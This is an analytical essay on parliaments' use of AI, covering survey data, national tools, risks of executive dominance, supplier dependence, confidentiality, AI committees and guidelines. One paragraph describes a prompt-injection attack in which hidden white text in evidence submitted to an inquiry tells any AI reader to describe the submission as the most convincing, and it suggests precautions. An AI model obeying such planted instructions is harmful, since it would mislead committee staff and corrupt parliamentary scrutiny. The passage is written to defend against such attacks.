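About 88 per cent of parliaments use AI, according to preliminary survey results from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments. The figure appears in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), a summary of a May meeting in Rome between officials from 23 parliaments. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, calls the full survey, published in November, the most complete picture of how parliaments adopt digital tools. The survey covers 118 chambers in 89 countries, fewer than half the world's total, and chambers that had adopted more of these tools may have been more willing to answer.

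The 88 per cent figure does not distinguish between parliaments that use software to transcribe speeches and those that use it to search government files. COSAC, the conference of EU parliaments' European affairs committees, surveyed how chambers use AI. Its *45th Bi-annual Report* records that 16 used it for research or finding information, 14 for translation and only five for analysing legislative proposals. None reported using it to manage citizens' correspondence, although constituents now write to members with the help of chatbots.

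COSAC also asked what benefits the chambers had observed, and 33 replied. They could choose more than one answer.

| Benefit | Chambers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Easier work processes | 25 |
| Time saved in drafting and research | 24 |
| Lower costs | 8 |
| Better access to legislative information | 6 |
| More engagement by citizens | 2 |

The listed benefits did not include better scrutiny of ministers. Some chambers added others, such as reduced mental load in the German Bundestag, but none mentioned a question to a minister that AI had made possible. Because the list omitted scrutiny, this is weak evidence that AI has failed to improve oversight, but it does suggest that parliaments think of AI mainly as an office tool.

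Official figures also miss much of the AI use in parliaments. The Rome meeting discussed "shadow AI", tools that members and staff use without their institution's approval. Some members buy them with their parliamentary allowances. In an internal survey of 518 parliamentary assistants at France's National Assembly, half said they used AI every day. Notizie.it's *Come l'intelligenza artificiale sta cambiando il lavoro parlamentare*, an Italian article on a study by the think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès, reports that the Assembly offered them no central, supervised tool. The Assembly had a charter on AI use, but few of the assistants interviewed knew of it.

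The French study also analysed 239 job advertisements and estimated that AI could do more than half the work in 55 per cent of parliamentary teams' tasks. Monitoring the news, managing diaries and answering outside requests were among the tasks most exposed to AI. Assistants who spent less time on diaries could read audit reports or write more social media posts, but the estimate does not show which of these members would prefer.

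### Systems in Italy, France and Mauritius

The Italian Chamber of Deputies, which hosted the Rome meeting, presented three AI tools in July 2025. Norma helps staff research legislation, MSE helps deputies write amendments, and DepuChat answers the public's questions about what deputies do. DepuChat helps voters check on deputies, which is a different link in the chain of delegation from deputies' oversight of ministers.

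The Chamber has a dedicated AI team and has trained members and staff, according to COSAC, but it still named a lack of tools suited to parliaments as one of its main difficulties. There appear to be no published figures for the three tools' accuracy or for how many deputies use them, so outsiders cannot tell how well the tools work.

The Italian Senate uses separate programs to classify bills, recognise references to other laws and process amendments. It told COSAC that AI had made its work more efficient and accurate. Both chambers of the French parliament use AI to sort amendments. When a bill receives hundreds of amendments, the software can group those that deal with the same article so staff can see which ones overlap. This helps with lawmaking, but it contributes to oversight only if staff spend the time they save on questioning the government.

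The National Assembly of Mauritius first adopted rules for AI and then built a portal that is closer to a research tool for members, generating answers from the Assembly's own structured records. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, compares the portal with a framework from the POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit. Under that framework, a system asked where a bill stands would consult the chamber's record, while an outside chatbot would have to guess. The foundation publishes Rey's newsletter, so the favourable comparison is not an independent evaluation. Parliamentary records also include ministers' statements to members, so a portal limited to those records could accurately reproduce a statement that was false.

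Parliaments could measure a search tool's accuracy using inquiries they have already finished. Staff could give the tool all the files from an old investigation and check whether it finds the documents the final report relied on, which might include some that took the original investigators months to find. The test would produce the numbers assumed in the invented example above, without relying on user satisfaction.

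### Ministers' answers drafted by software

Government departments can use AI to prepare answers to parliamentary questions. For a written question, a language model could search earlier answers, extract the department's usual position and draft a reply in the same terms. For an oral question, it could also predict the member's follow-up questions. In January 2025 the British government announced Parlex, a tool that searches decades of parliamentary debates to help officials understand members' views. Governments do not usually label the answers that a model helped to draft, so outsiders cannot count them.

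Members would benefit from faster answers, and officials who spend less time on wording might spend more on finding the facts. But a model that drafts from old answers will tend to repeat their mistakes. In 2017 such a tool could have used the department's previous assurances that Robodebt was lawful to write a fluent defence of the scheme. The 2014 legal advice would have helped only if the tool had access to it and somebody wanted it included.

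A minister who read out a figure fabricated by an AI model would normally have misled Parliament by accident. Under the *Ministerial Code*, they would have to correct the error but not offer to resign. More use of AI could therefore lead to more false answers for which no minister has to offer to resign. Departments could reduce the risk by recording where each figure came from and who checked it, and a committee could ask to see that record.

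Members can use AI to challenge evasive answers. Software could compare everything a department has said about a program over ten years and show when the wording changed. It could also help one member table hundreds of questions, which would delay answers to other members' questions.

The Italian Senate told COSAC that it worries AI could be used for obstruction. In 2015 one of its members, Roberto Calderoli, used software to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform, and the Senate's president ruled most of them out. That software could only vary the text mechanically, but a language model can make each amendment look different and plausible. A presiding officer would then find it harder to reject them in bulk without also rejecting some serious ones.

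### Testing the claim of executive dominance

Franklin De Vrieze expects AI to shift power further towards governments within a few years unless parliaments and courts acquire similar tools. He works for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, and makes this argument in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*. A government with AI could analyse more information and act on it faster, while opaque systems would make its decisions harder for parliament to follow.

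De Vrieze offers examples but no measurements. He points out that Chinese companies supplied surveillance systems to countries including Ecuador, Zimbabwe and Serbia, where the systems helped agencies watch opponents, activists and journalists with little parliamentary oversight. These examples support the claim that AI can strengthen an executive. They are poor evidence for his remedy, because a parliament that cannot stop its government from buying a surveillance system needs power over the purchase more than it needs AI tools of its own.

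Governments have large advantages over parliaments. They hold the data, and parliaments see only what they can obtain. Governments can also spend much more, as the roughly 1,500 British government contracts for AI suggest. Of the 33 chambers that answered COSAC's question on obstacles, 16 named their budgets as a main difficulty. Parliaments at the Rome meeting considered a lack of capacity a bigger barrier than a lack of money, and only a few had created posts for AI specialists.

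Members have received little help with AI. Of 36 EU chambers that told COSAC about training, 25 had trained their staff but only seven had also trained members. Of 25 chambers that described the work of their AI teams or staff, 22 mentioned developing or coordinating tools for parliamentary work and 12 mentioned advising members or committees.

Yet a smaller organisation could gain more from the same tool. A committee with four staff might be able to read a department's files for the first time. The department's 400 analysts could already read them, so software saves the department money but may add little to what it knows. Commercial models are also cheap enough for individual assistants to use, as the French survey shows. In *Call for Papers on Artificial Intelligence in Parliament*, Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto warn that AI may obscure who is responsible for a decision, but also suggest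 that it may reduce inequalities between parliaments and governments. They invite other scholars to investigate, so the question is still open among researchers.

Governments do not always use their advantages well either. The British departments that the Public Accounts Committee examined had outdated computers, poor data and many unfilled technical jobs. A department that cannot combine its own records will not soon have the complete view of the country implied by De Vrieze's argument.

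Good search tools could help a parliament gain on its government if it also has strong rights to documents, but without those rights it would probably fall further behind. If AI lets a committee read files quickly, its main limit becomes the number of files it can obtain, and a government that wants to avoid scrutiny has more reason to refuse them. The government could also hand over far more material than before, much of it written by software. In the invented search, a department that added 20,000 irrelevant files would create another 1,000 false alarms without hiding anything.

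De Vrieze's argument is strongest for poorer countries. Their parliaments may lack the money, expertise and equipment to keep up, and the IPU found that the least digitally advanced parliaments had almost no rules or structures for governing AI. But governments in poorer countries usually dominated parliament before they had any AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to track a group of countries over time to see whether parliaments lost more disputes over documents, budgets and appointments where the government had adopted AI and parliament had not.

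### Suppliers, secret papers and mistakes

Two weeks before the Rome meeting, a supplier switched off a model that one parliament relied on. Staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. If this happened during an inquiry, the new model might flag different files from the old one, and the committee would have to repeat the search or explain why it had treated two batches of evidence differently.

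Most parliaments cannot avoid outside suppliers. Officials in Rome thought complete independence was neither realistic nor desirable, and preferred to combine commercial models with stricter control over sensitive data and important decisions. They recommended that each parliament list its dependencies, try to reduce them, and plan for an interruption.

Dependence on a supplier can also weaken oversight. Irish members use Microsoft Copilot, and committees increasingly want to question companies like Microsoft. A contract does not prevent tough questioning, but a parliament that could not work for a week without a company's product has less freedom to threaten that company. *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the European Parliament called in November 2026 for EU institutions to give priority to European tools. That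 would reduce dependence on American companies but leave parliaments dependent on European ones.

Confidentiality limits how committees can use AI. An AI assistant with access to a parliament's emails and shared folders might put a passage from an unpublished committee report into a note for someone who should not see it. Officials in Rome suggested labelling sensitive documents so that the software ignores them, which works only if staff label every document correctly. The Spanish parliament told COSAC that it also has to teach staff not to upload private papers to services that may use them to train models. Intelligence committees face the strictest limits, so their members may get the least help from AI, although they also have the least access to outside information.

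Agents add another risk, called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the system will process. A company could submit evidence to an inquiry with a line in tiny white type instructing any AI reader to describe the submission as the most convincing. Staff who read only the AI's summary would not see the line. The obvious precautions are to strip hidden text from documents and to have a person read submissions from anyone with much at stake.

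Ordinary errors worry parliaments most. In COSAC's survey, 26 of 33 chambers named accuracy or reliability as a main challenge. The Czech lower house said it had suitable tools but also "serious concerns about the reliability of the responses obtained". An invented quotation in a committee report does more harm than an error in a diary, because it gives the minister a reason to dismiss the whole report.

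Better software might reduce these errors but worsen a longer-term problem that the officials in Rome identified. Junior staff learn how a parliament works by summarising evidence, checking references and drafting routine papers. If AI does this work, in ten years a committee may have fewer experienced clerks who can notice when a department's answer, or the software's summary of it, looks wrong.

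### A new committee in Ireland and an existing one in South Africa

Ireland's parliament created a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with an initial mandate of two and a half years. South Africa's parliament left the subject to its long-standing committee on communications and digital technologies. The IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) summarises a May 2026 webinar at which a member of each committee described its work.

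| | Ireland | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | New, and only for AI | Existing, for communications and digital technology |
| Scope | AI in all government departments | National AI policy, related laws and regulators |
| Work so far | Evidence on democracy, education, justice, public services and deepfakes, and an interim report in December 2025 | Scrutiny of the draft policy, and a review of how far data protection and cybercrime laws cover harm from AI |
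| Expertise | A council of academics advises the committee | Parliament is introducing basic training for members |

The Irish committee suits a technology that every department can use. It can compare how the justice and education ministries test their systems, and apply what it learns from one inquiry to the next. Ireland has also divided responsibility for the EU's AI Act among 15 regulators, with a new AI Office to coordinate them, so a committee for any single department would see only part of their work.

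A specialised committee could, however, give other committees an excuse to ignore AI. A member who knew welfare law had a better chance of spotting the mistake in Robodebt than one who knew about machine learning. The Irish committee would need to share its work with the committee responsible for each department, perhaps by questioning witnesses together.

South Africa's committee already had a minister to question and an established relationship with the department. This helped when the minister withdrew the draft AI policy, because the committee could demand an explanation without first arguing that the matter was within its remit. But if software wrongly denied people social grants, the case would mainly concern another committee, whose members might know much less about AI.

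The Irish committee's deputy chair, James Geoghegan, suggested that a permanent AI committee may be the best long-term arrangement. He may be right, but he has an interest in keeping a committee he helps to lead. The two accounts describe how each parliament organised the work, but neither names a government system that a department changed or withdrew because of the committee's questions, so they don't establish which arrangement gets better results.

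The European Parliament has proposed a further option, an "AI observatory" that would support its existing committees with research, including on how AI affects the balance between EU institutions. Members who know the subject would still do the questioning, but with technical help. The proposal is "budget-neutral", so the staff would presumably have to come from other work.

### Guidelines and who has to follow them

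Two sets of international recommendations from 2024 share the title *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*. Neither binds a parliament that has not adopted it.

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy published its version first, with 40 guidelines on ethics, privacy and security, governance, system design, training and other subjects. De Vrieze's article presents them as part of the answer to executive dominance, since parliaments would have to use AI well to keep up with governments. The IPU's version calls for a strategy, clear governance, attention to ethics, and risk management. *Guidelines for AI in parliaments*, Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry for the document, stresses the document's principle that AI should support people's abilities and not replace them, especially in democratic debate and decisions.

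The IPU has since added a Maturity Framework for parliaments to assess how well they manage AI. The IPU's *Introducing the AI Maturity Framework* (2026) describes the aim as moving from unplanned use to a deliberate approach across the whole institution. The IPU reports that when the Spanish Senate applied the framework to itself, it found that impressive technical work could conceal gaps.

The IPU's latest survey report also recommends that parliaments work on governance first, then data, then technology. It recommends a policy on permitted uses, human review of what AI produces, and records of how people use it. Rey reports that Unathi Thosago, the South African parliament's chief information officer, disagrees with this order and thinks parliaments should work on all three at once so that they don't fall behind in any. His view fits the facts better, because most parliaments already use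 AI and can no longer write the rules before they start.

Some chambers have made their own rules on AI use. In November 2025, the office that runs the lower house of the Polish parliament adopted binding rules on how all its employees use AI, including AI features in ordinary office software. Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document, according to Rey. A fully automated document loses its official value, and nobody may cite it as an official source even if it is correct.

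The Chilean rule makes clear that a person must take responsibility for an official text. But it depends on honest declarations, which the South African policy scandal suggests staff may not always make. Mark Egge, a speaker at an American conference of state legislatures, argued instead that the amount of human review should depend on how much is at stake. This would save time on routine work, but somebody must first decide what counts as routine, and a letter that looks routine to a parliament's staff may matter a lot to the person who wrote it.

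POPVOX's framework permanently reserves voting, signing and authenticating the official record for people, and allows more AI in drafting and in monitoring the government. Officials in Rome were more concerned with how human control would work in practice. They argued that before a parliament deploys an agent, it should decide who will supervise it, how, and at which points in the work. Green's research on human oversight suggests that parliaments should also test whether the supervisors notice the agent's mistakes. A committee could do this by planting a few known errors in the material and counting how many its staff catch.
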